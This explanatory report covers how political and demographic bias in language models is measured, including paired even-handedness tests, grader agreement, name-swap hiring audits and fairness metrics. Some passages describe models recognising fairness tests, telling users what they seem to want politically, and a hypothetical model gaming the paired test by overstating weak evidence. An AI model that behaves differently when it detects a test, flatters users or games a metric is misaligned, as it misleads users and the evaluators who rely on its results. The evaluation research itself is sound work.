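Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025, at first using a test that people ran by hand. In November 2025 it released an automated version. The test uses paired prompts, which make requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Its 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task.

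The tasks include writing arguments, persuasive essays, stories and jokes, reviewing evidence, and giving the model's own opinion. This variety matters because a model could explain both parties' policies equally well and still write funnier stories for one of them.

The model answers the two prompts separately. A model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judges whether the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the test, gives different criteria for different tasks: evidence and persuasiveness for arguments; originality, execution and how engaging the text is for creative writing; and completeness, clarity and accuracy for explanations.

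The testers record the probability that the grader gives to option C, and count a pair as even if it passes 0.5:

even-handedness = pairs with P(C) above 0.5 / all pairs

The cut-off makes the result easy to read but discards information. A model whose pairs all got a probability of 0.55 would score 100%, and one whose pairs all got 0.45 would score 0%, though the grader's probabilities differ by only 0.1. Real results are more spread out, but small changes in probability can still shift a score noticeably if many pairs lie near the cut-off.

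The grader also gives each answer two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how far it acknowledges opposing perspectives and one for how far it refuses the request. For each measure, the testers add the probabilities of ratings 4 and 5, average the result over the two answers in a pair, and apply the same cut-off of 0.5.

The refusal score is necessary because a model that declined every request would treat both sides alike and could get a perfect score for even-handedness. But the refusal score can miss refusals that affect only one side. If the grader gives a 0.95 probability of refusal to one side's answer and 0.01 to the other's, the average is 0.48. The pair then doesn't count as a refusal if the testers average before applying the cut-off, as their description suggests. The even-handedness score should catch this case, since one answer is plainly better.

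The score for opposing perspectives is harder to interpret. Anthropic treats a higher score as better, but a rating of 5 describes an answer so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Counterarguments improve a review of the evidence, but they may spoil a persuasive essay, which someone might want for debate practice.

### What the models scored

The November 2025 results were as follows.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals | Ran with a system prompt? |
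|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% | Yes |

These figures are for models that their developers have since replaced, and the test conditions were not identical. Claude ran with a system prompt that included instructions on political even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably change the scores, so GPT-5's 89% may not reflect what ChatGPT users saw at the time. Anthropic also first published Sonnet 4.5's score for opposing perspectives as 28%, then corrected it to 35% eleven days later, which moved Sonnet from behind Grok and Llama to ahead of both.

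Anthropic has continued to use the test. In April, its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, gave 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 94.9% for the earlier Mythos 5, both without a system prompt. The number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to about 23. The refusal score also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%, so the model did not become more even by declining more requests. Most of the gain came from humorous stories that argue a political position and from requests to convince the user of something.

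Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 was more likely than its successor, Opus 5, to give one side a fuller treatment or to attach disclaimers to only one side's essay. With the system prompt from Claude's consumer app, the share of answers acknowledging opposing perspectives rose from 59.5% for Opus 4.8 to 75.8% for Opus 5.

Comparisons between models in the same report, under the same settings, are safer than drawing a trend from all these scores, which would be a mistake. Before testing Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic changed how the test handles answers that partly appear outside the normal chat text, and the scores of earlier models shifted slightly. Letting the model reason at length before answering made no significant difference in the November 2025 test, but in June 2026 it made all three Claude models in the comparison more even-handed.

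### What the percentage leaves out

A score for even-handedness doesn't reveal which side gets the better answers. Suppose that a model gives uneven answers to 10 of 100 pairs. Its score is 90% if five of those pairs favour the left and five favour the right, and it is also 90% if all ten favour the left. Only the second model has a slant. A second measure would separate them:

net lean = (uneven pairs favouring the left − uneven pairs favouring the right) / all pairs

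The net lean is 0% for the first model and 10% for the second. If each uneven pair were equally likely to favour either side, all ten would favour the same side only about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the second model's lean. A split of eight to two would be much weaker evidence of slant, because a split at least that lopsided occurs by chance about 11% of the time. The full test can distinguish slant from chance more reliably, because a score of 95% on 1,350 pairs leaves about 68 uneven pairs to examine.

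This measure would take almost no extra work, because the grader already chooses between A and B and testers need only record which side each prompt came from. They should also break the result down by topic, because opposite leans can cancel out, as they did in Grok's default responses to the PARETO issues.

Every pair also counts equally, however often people raise its topic. A model that is uneven on all nine pairs for five topics and even on the other 145 would have 45 uneven pairs out of 1,350 and score 96.7%. If those five topics were abortion, guns, immigration, policing and taxes, and they made up 40% of users' political requests, users would get uneven treatment in far more than 3.3% of those requests. Anthropic acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public.

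Then there is the margin of error. If the pairs were independent, the usual 95% margin for a score of 95% would be

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1350) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

But pairs on the same topic are not independent. A model that writes a weaker essay for one side of the abortion debate will probably also write a weaker speech for it. With nine pairs per topic, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + 8ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results on the same topic. A modest correlation of 0.2 raises the margin to 1.9 points. If all nine pairs on a topic always gave the same result, the test would in effect have only 150 pairs, and the margin would be 3.5 points.

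The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because both have a margin of error. For scores around 95%, the margin for the difference is about 1.6 points if the pairs are independent and 2.6 points if they have a correlation of 0.2. The one-point differences between Gemini, Grok, Opus and Sonnet in 2025 are therefore too small to rank them, and Anthropic describes the four as similar. Llama's score was clearly lower. The 3.4-point improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 also looks real, since the margin for that difference is about 2.2 points even with the correlation. None of these margins includes mistakes by the grader, and adding more pairs to the test would not reduce that error.

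### OpenAI's five levels of slant

OpenAI published a different kind of test in October 2025. It covers 100 topics, each with five versions of a question: charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. The topics come from the main American parties' platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version calls border enforcement racist and mentions children dying, while the charged conservative version describes an invasion and proposes using the military.

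The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five kinds of bias in each answer:

- User invalidation, where the model dismisses the user's viewpoint in political terms, for instance by putting the user's own phrase in scare quotes.
- User escalation, where it repeats and amplifies the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression, where it presents a political opinion as its own.
- Asymmetric coverage, where it emphasises one legitimate perspective or omits others, although the user did not request a one-sided answer.
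- Political refusal, where it declines a political question without a valid reason.

The grader then gives the answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where 0 is best. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older ones.

The size of that improvement depends partly on the lowest achievable score. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, do not score zero. A fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would remove more than half of the bias that a model could realistically avoid if those answers scored, say, 0.05, but about a third if they scored 0.01.

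Bias was rare on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. When it appeared, it was mostly personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation. Charged liberal questions made the answers less objective than charged conservative questions did, in both the GPT-5 models and the older ones. This asymmetry bears most directly on slant, because a model that amplified every angry user's politics equally would be sycophantic but would not favour a side.

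But the asymmetry has at least two possible causes. The models may go along more readily with liberal users, or the liberal questions may be more provocative. The five versions of a question are not exact mirror images. In the published examples, the mildly liberal question about the border is about why conservatives oppose immigrants crossing it, while the mildly conservative one is about the costs of an open border. To separate these causes, testers could have people from both parties rate how provocative each question is, then compare the answers to questions with similar ratings.

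OpenAI's test also measures something different from Anthropic's. OpenAI's grader scores each answer against a standard of objectivity, while Anthropic's compares two answers with each other. A model that volunteered its own opinion on every topic but treated both sides with equal care could do well on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness and badly on OpenAI's. A model that wrote slightly weaker essays for conservatives could lose points on Anthropic's test without showing any of OpenAI's five kinds of bias, because the user asked for a one-sided essay. GPT-5's improvement over earlier models on OpenAI's test is therefore consistent with its placing fifth of six on Anthropic's a month later.

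Both tests mostly concern American politics, although researchers have since applied Anthropic's rubric in 16 languages. Anthropic's test covers only single answers to short prompts, so it would not detect a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

### Why 0.01% of traffic says little

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers show signs of political bias. The figure sounds like near-perfection, but most people use ChatGPT for things like recipes, code and emails, where political bias has little chance to appear. What matters to someone discussing politics is

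share of political answers with bias = biased answers / political answers

Suppose that 0.01% of all answers are biased and that all of the biased answers are about politics. If 1% of all answers are political, then 1% of the political answers are biased. If only 0.1% are political, then 10% of the political answers are biased. The overall rate is 0.01% in both cases. Even at that rate, a billion answers would include 100,000 biased ones. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

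A more useful study would sample only political conversations. If testers drew 1,000 of them and found bias in 20, they could report a rate of 2%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points. They could also report separate rates for liberal and conservative users, which an average over all traffic cannot show.

Real requests do not come in opposing pairs, so a grader who sees a single answer can spot a personal opinion or a scare quote but cannot tell whether a user who wanted the opposite essay would have received a better one. Testers can get around this by writing an opposing version of each real request and running both.

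### How far two graders agree

Both tests depend on model graders. To check its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models grade answers to a sample of 250 prompts. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92% of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time.

That sounds reassuring, but graders agree easily when most pairs are even. Two graders who each labelled 90% of pairs as even at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

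κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With 92% observed agreement and 82% expected, κ is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. Anthropic reports almost the same value, 0.55, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 for the two Claude models. It calls both moderate agreement. Because so many pairs are even, it recommends the comparison with people as a better guide.

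Suppose two graders each mark 10 out of 100 pairs as uneven and agree on 92 pairs overall. They must both have marked the same 6 pairs, while each marked another 4 that the other considered even. Together they flagged 14 pairs but agreed on only 6 of them. Most of their agreement is about even pairs, and they often disagree about the uneven ones, which a developer needs to find.

This also limits what scores near 100% can show. When a grader marks only 23 of a model's 1,350 prompt pairs as uneven, a different grader might mark a largely different set. The score would still be high, but a rise from 98% to 99% could reflect how the grader judges as much as how the model behaves.

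For opposing perspectives, the agreement between Claude and GPT-5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it comes from an adjustment the testers made. They could see only GPT-5's choices, not its probabilities, so they set the cut-off for Claude's probabilities to match those choices as closely as possible. The best match was at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5, so GPT-5 evidently had a much lower threshold for calling an answer hedged.

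### The disagreement over Llama 4

The two graders differed most over the even-handedness of Llama 4. When Anthropic checked the answers by hand, it found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, without doing what the user wanted. GPT-5 also gave this rating to some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

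Claude's grading fits the written criteria better, because those criteria include evidence and persuasiveness, and a vague answer is less helpful than a full one. On that basis, Llama's low score reflects a real fault. A user who wanted a speech and got a remark about the complexity of the issue would probably agree with Claude's grading. Still, two graders can apply the same written instructions and measure somewhat different things. GPT-5's grades seem to have depended more on neutral tone, and Claude's more on substance.

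Anthropic also found a correlation of 0.86 between the scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave when grading models for even-handedness. There were six models and one scored far below the rest, so the correlation mainly shows that both graders put the same model near the bottom, and it is weak evidence about the order of the others.

### Should a developer's own model be the grader?

A company that evaluates its own model has an obvious conflict of interest. When Claude is also the grader, it may rate its own style of argument too highly, because similar training shaped both the answers and the judgments. OpenAI's test has the same problem, since GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the top-scoring models.

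Anthropic replies that GPT-5 gave broadly similar results as the grader, and that anyone can rerun the test because the prompts and grading instructions are public. Gemini and Grok also scored slightly higher than both Claude models in its published results, which would be unexpected if the grader simply favoured Claude models.

The paired test also protects against grader bias because the grader compares two answers from the same model. A general preference for Claude's style should favour both answers and largely cancel out. OpenAI's test lacks this protection because its grader scores each answer alone. If GPT-5 thinking rates GPT-5's tone as more objective than GPT-4o's, GPT-5 gets a better score even if the two models have the same political slant. OpenAI reduced this risk by checking its grader against reference answers during development, but it wrote those answers itself.

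Neither test corrects for a political blind spot that the writer and grader share. Suppose Claude omits the most convincing argument from its essays for one side because that argument was rare in its training data. When Claude grades the essays, it may miss the omission for the same reason. A grader from another company helps only if its training did not leave the same gap.

The objection is therefore a reason to add a grader from another source, but the published scores still have some value. Outside reviewers can also look for problems that model graders have missed. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was working with three organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project, on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

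### Agreement is not accuracy

Even graders from different companies can make the same errors. Suppose that 20 of 100 pairs are uneven, and two graders miss the same 15. They agree on every pair, but the model scores 95% when it should score 80%. Their agreement shows only that they are consistent, so checking whether they are correct requires comparing their grades with the right answers.

Models from different companies make similar political judgments. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three political questionnaires to 26 models, ten times each. Nearly all the models scored as economically left and socially libertarian, and their positions changed little between runs. The models then labelled the slant of about 1,000 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, using only the headline and opening paragraph.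 They correctly identified 19.2% of the far-left articles but only 2.0% of the far-right ones, and they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning.

A large panel of such models could agree and still be wrong. It is harder to say which way their errors would skew a test of political bias. A grader that overlooks far-right content would miss some slant to the right, and one that labels neutral text as left-leaning would report false slant to the left. The reference labels, which come from organisations that monitor media bias, are also imperfect, and Sakhawat and colleagues treat them as benchmarks rather than absolute truth. The opening of a far-right article may also contain nothing that reveals its slant.

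Even a politically neutral grader can give a wrong even-handedness score when the evidence favours one side, because an accurate model will give that side the better-supported answer. Suppose one prompt asks for research showing that nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity than coal, and another asks for research showing that it kills fewer. An honest answer to the second will have much stronger evidence, so the grader may count the pair as uneven. A model could raise its score by overstating the evidence for the first claim. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* makes the related point that models focused on factual accuracy can appear biased when the facts point one way. A score of 100% is therefore a sensible target only for pairs where both sides have comparable evidence or the dispute is about values.

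Human judges alone do not solve this problem. Hall, a political scientist who co-wrote the 2025 study of perceived slant, told Stanford's business school that people might perceive even a plain statement of facts as biased. He and his co-authors plan to test this on questions where the facts are clear. Graders from both parties are still useful because they can notice when an essay omits their side's best argument.

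Testers can also measure a grader's accuracy by planting faults. They would start with pairs of answers that people from both sides consider equally good, then weaken one answer in each pair, for example by deleting its best evidence or adding a disclaimer. They would weaken the liberal answer in half the pairs and the conservative answer in the other half. Since the testers know which answer is weaker, they can check the grader's judgments. If the grader identifies 46 of 50 weakened liberal answers but only 33 of 50 weakened conservative ones, it has a slant of its own, however often it agrees with other graders.

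## How are outputs tested for unequal treatment of groups of people?

Testers can often check for unequal treatment of groups without the graders needed to evaluate political essays. In a counterfactual test, they change one detail of an input, such as a job applicant's name, and check whether the output changes.

Economists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés. Most employers received four, two with names typical of White Americans and two with names typical of Black Americans. The researchers chose names from birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were far more common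 among Black babies but many people did not associate with a race.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Because the researchers had assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap. A White name raised the chance of a callback by about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White applicants, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black applicants.

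### Running the test on a language model

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this design to 14 language models. Using the same template throughout, they told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a real job posting and an invented candidate profile, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

In one test, each candidate had two versions, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name, and both had the same education, work history, age and sex. A tester needs several names for each group because, with only one, an odd reaction to that name would look like a reaction to the whole group.

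A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, even at settings meant to prevent this. Testers should therefore rerun some prompts and record how often the answer changes. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call this rate the noise floor and cite a medical AI agent that changed its action in 8.7% of reruns. If a model changes 9% of its answers when testers swap the names in prompts and 9% when they change nothing, the swaps are no evidence of bias.

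Random changes should favour each group about equally often, so the next step is to compare the directions. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. In the other pairs it treated both alike. The gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 pairs = 2.12 percentage points

Chance would almost never produce a split this lopsided across 1,396 uneven pairs. Gao and colleagues calculated a 95% range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap by resampling whole job postings, because the four pairs they made for each posting were not independent.

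Testers who make many comparisons also have to allow for false alarms. Young and Matthews tested 17 models on patients in pain, varying the patients' race and sex, and made 1,386 comparisons in their larger study. At the usual 5% threshold, about 69 of these would look significant even if the models treated everyone alike. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant differences.

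A result like that does not prove equal treatment. Young and Matthews could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale, but in their smaller study they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. An audit should therefore state the smallest gap it could have detected.

### Which applicants the models favour

GPT-3.5 favoured White applicants, as the employers had, and favoured men by 1.92 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White applicants, and nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues also tested twelve of the newer models for sex bias, and ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

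Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the direction of the bias. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, likewise found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and suspect that efforts to correct bias went too far. The explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it, and Gao and colleagues included only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5. The preference for women also appears outside American job applications. In a Japanese setting, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that four of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored candidates with female names significantly higher than identical candidates with male names.

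Other kinds of model can have the opposite bias. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) examines models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%, according to the University of Washington. A person who makes the final decision may not correct this bias. In another experiment at the university, 528 people choosing between job candidates showed little racial bias on their own, but copied the bias in a simulated AI system's recommendations when they received them.

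The result of a bias test also depends on which decision the tester measures. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 were on average about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Yet most of the models recommended lower pay for women. An employer that tested only hiring decisions would have missed the disadvantage in pay.

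### How realistic details bring gaps back

A test can also miss bias because its prompts are too simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés with different names and a warning not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates nearly disappeared. The gaps were larger when the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

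The gaps returned, reaching 12 percentage points, even though the warnings were still in the prompt. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. For example, when the prompt included a description of Meta, the race gap in a small model from the French company Mistral grew from 2 to 11 points.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's description and answered directly. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% brought the gaps back. The gaps stayed about the same after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that those phrases don't explain the direction of the gaps.

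The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An employer who read only the explanations would have found plausible, neutral reasons for each decision, so reading them is no substitute for comparing the model's decisions.

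Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction. To check that the test could detect bias, they planted gaps of known size in the data. The test measured a planted gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

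This is encouraging evidence about recent models, but it does not show that they have overcome the problem Karvonen and Marks found. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, without company descriptions or strict hiring limits, and the 2025 models had also looked fair with simple prompts. Researchers still need to test current models with realistic prompts that include these details.

The new study also found two ways a test can distort its own results. Candidates at the top of a list gained 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any group difference, so testers should vary the order. The models also tended to recognise an obvious test. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted one application under four names, the models ranked all four equally. When asked the purpose of the request, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also gave equal ranks when only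 a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. When the researchers mixed applications of varying quality, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias without being asked only 2% of the time.

### Comparing groups of real applicants

Counterfactual tests compare identical applicants, but real applicants differ. An auditor who has records from a working system can compare its results for each group. The simplest measure is the ratio of selection rates. If a system selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, the ratio is

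(30/100) / (45/100) = 0.67

This is below the four-fifths mark that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. But with so few applicants, the 95% range for the ratio runs from about 0.46 to 0.96.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates also give a ratio of 0.67, but the gap between them was 3.2 percentage points instead of 15, so an auditor should report both rates as well as the ratio. A low ratio doesn't establish bias by itself, because one group may have had more applicants with a required licence. Bias is also possible when the rates are equal, since the system may have held a better-qualified group to a higher standard.

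Other measures compare the system's predictions with what later happened. For a tool that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime, they are:

- The false-positive rate, which is the share of people who do not reoffend that the tool labels high risk.
- The miss rate, or false-negative rate, which is the share of people who reoffend that the tool labels low risk.
- The predictive value, which is the share of people with a high-risk label who go on to reoffend.

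In hiring, auditors can rarely calculate the two error rates, because employers do not find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

### Why the measures conflict

These measures can lead to opposite conclusions, as they did in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

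Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV be the predictive value, FNR the miss rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people in a group of size N. The tool correctly labels N × p × (1 − FNR) of them high risk, and for each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong high-risk labels by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

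Suppose the tool has a predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 300 | 180 |
| Other people with a high-risk label | 200 | 120 |
| Predictive value | 300/500 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |
| Miss rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/300 = 40% |
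| False-positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in Group 1 are more than twice as likely as those in Group 2 to get a high-risk label. The tool could equalise the error rates by wrongly labelling 280 people in Group 2 as high-risk instead of 120. But then only 180 of the 460 high-risk labels in that group would be correct. The label's predictive value, which is the chance that a person labelled high-risk will reoffend, would fall to 39% in Group 2 while staying at 60% in Group 1.

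In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. Even if predictive values and miss rates were equal for both groups, this difference would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap in false-positive rates was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

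The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, but neither is common. The recorded base rates may also be biased. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same behaviour, that group will appear to reoffend more often than it does. A tool could then look equally reliable for both groups only because the records are wrong.

An auditor has to choose whose idea of fairness to apply. A defendant who will not reoffend has most reason to care about false positives, a judge needs a risk label to mean the same thing for everyone, and a future victim may care most about false negatives. The auditor can publish every measure, but a single verdict of "fair" or "biased" gives one of these concerns priority. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", so the people a system affects have as much right to a say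 in that choice as the statisticians who run the audit.

### What a name swap can miss

A name can suggest more than a person's race or sex. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues asked 11,530 people about 1,000 names. On average, respondents assumed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White names. Even when respondents were told a person's education, they placed people with Black names in a lower social class. *AgentFairBench* (2026) found a similar problem with models. One model rated people with Hispanic names as foreign-born in 70% of ratings and another did so in 100%, compared with at most 10% for people with Black or White names.

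Names that clearly signal race may also signal class, and choosing different names only partly solves this problem. Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to recognise a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen or Nia, than if it was more common among those of less educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn or Tanisha. If otherwise identical résumés are treated differently, that is still bias, since neither race nor class is a relevant reason to reject someone, but the tester cannot be sure which one caused it.

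Name swaps also miss bias that depends on how people write. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a name, earlier conversations, an explicit label or African American dialect. Names and earlier conversations produced little or no average difference between Black and White users. Dialect and explicit labels often produced a difference, and in GPT-5.2's legal advice the choice of cue could change which group appeared to have the advantage.

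Rewriting a question in another dialect also changes its grammar and wording, so the models may have reacted to those features rather than to race. Either way, a user could get worse advice because of how they write, and someone who tested only names could miss this and conclude that the model is fair.

Tests for gender bias can vary the wording of a résumé as well as the name at the top. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in their names, titles, pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models each estimated salaries in the roles of an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten cases, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

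In a smaller experiment with four of the models, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases, but a male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Swapping only the name would have missed much of the gap. However, a tester would still have to decide whether "decisive" is a relevant reason for higher pay in a particular job. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the size of the gap may be different in current systems.

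Finally, equal averages can hide unequal treatment of subgroups. Suppose a system evaluates four equal-sized subgroups and selects 50% of White men, 30% of Black men, 30% of White women and 50% of Black women. It selects 40% of men, women, White applicants and Black applicants, so the selection ratios by sex and by race are both 1.0. But it selects Black men at only three-fifths the rate of White men.

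VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which leading models favoured women overall but disadvantaged Black men. In Wilson and Caliskan's study, the ranking models never favoured Black men's names over White men's. Checking combinations of race and gender in a counterfactual test requires only more requests. An audit of real applicants is harder because a subgroup may contain too few people for a reliable comparison, as in opinion surveys.

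## Do test results hold when the user, language or product changes?

Most tests of political slant use a fixed set of English questions and give the model no information about the user. Real users mention their jobs and opinions, write in dozens of languages, and use products that add memory and web search. Each of these differences can change the model's answers, just as a user's dialect can change the advice they get, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

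### The questionnaire tradition

The first tests of models' politics used questionnaires designed for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements. Respondents choose one of four options for each, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and the quiz places them on an economic axis and a social one. In 2023 Hartmann and colleagues used it to place ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter, and other researchers reported similar results for more models.

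The quiz's design affects the score. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, count 36 statements where agreeing is the right-wing answer and only 20 where it is the left-wing one. The other six are not political. If mild agreement counts as one point, a model that mildly agrees with everything scores

(36 − 20) / 62 = +0.26

on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). It would look slightly right-wing merely because it tends to agree. Models score well to the left in spite of this, so the imbalance cannot explain their lean and may hide part of it.

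In 2024 Röttger and colleagues raised a broader objection in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. Researchers often had to force models to pick one of the Political Compass quiz's options. The answers changed depending on how they forced the choice, when they made small changes to the wording, and when they let the models reply in their own words.

### Telling the model who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions fixed and changed only the information the model had about the user. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass Test, a shorter political quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, which had recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered.

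To compare a model with each party, they used the Wasserstein distance. It measures how far, on average, one set of answers would have to move along the scale of options to match another. Suppose a question has three options, ordered from left to right. Democrats chose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and Republicans 20%, 30% and 50%. If a model picks the first option, its distances, divided by the largest possible distance of 2, are

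to Democrats: (0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 2 = 0.20
to Republicans: (0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) / 2 = 0.65

With no information about the user, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. The researchers then took the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans and put one sentence before each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| What the user says | Answers closer to Democrats' (range over six models) | Model thinks the user wants the Democratic answer (average) |
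|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| "Progressive Democrat" | 85–93% | 87% |
| "Conservative Republican" | 14–43% | 19% |

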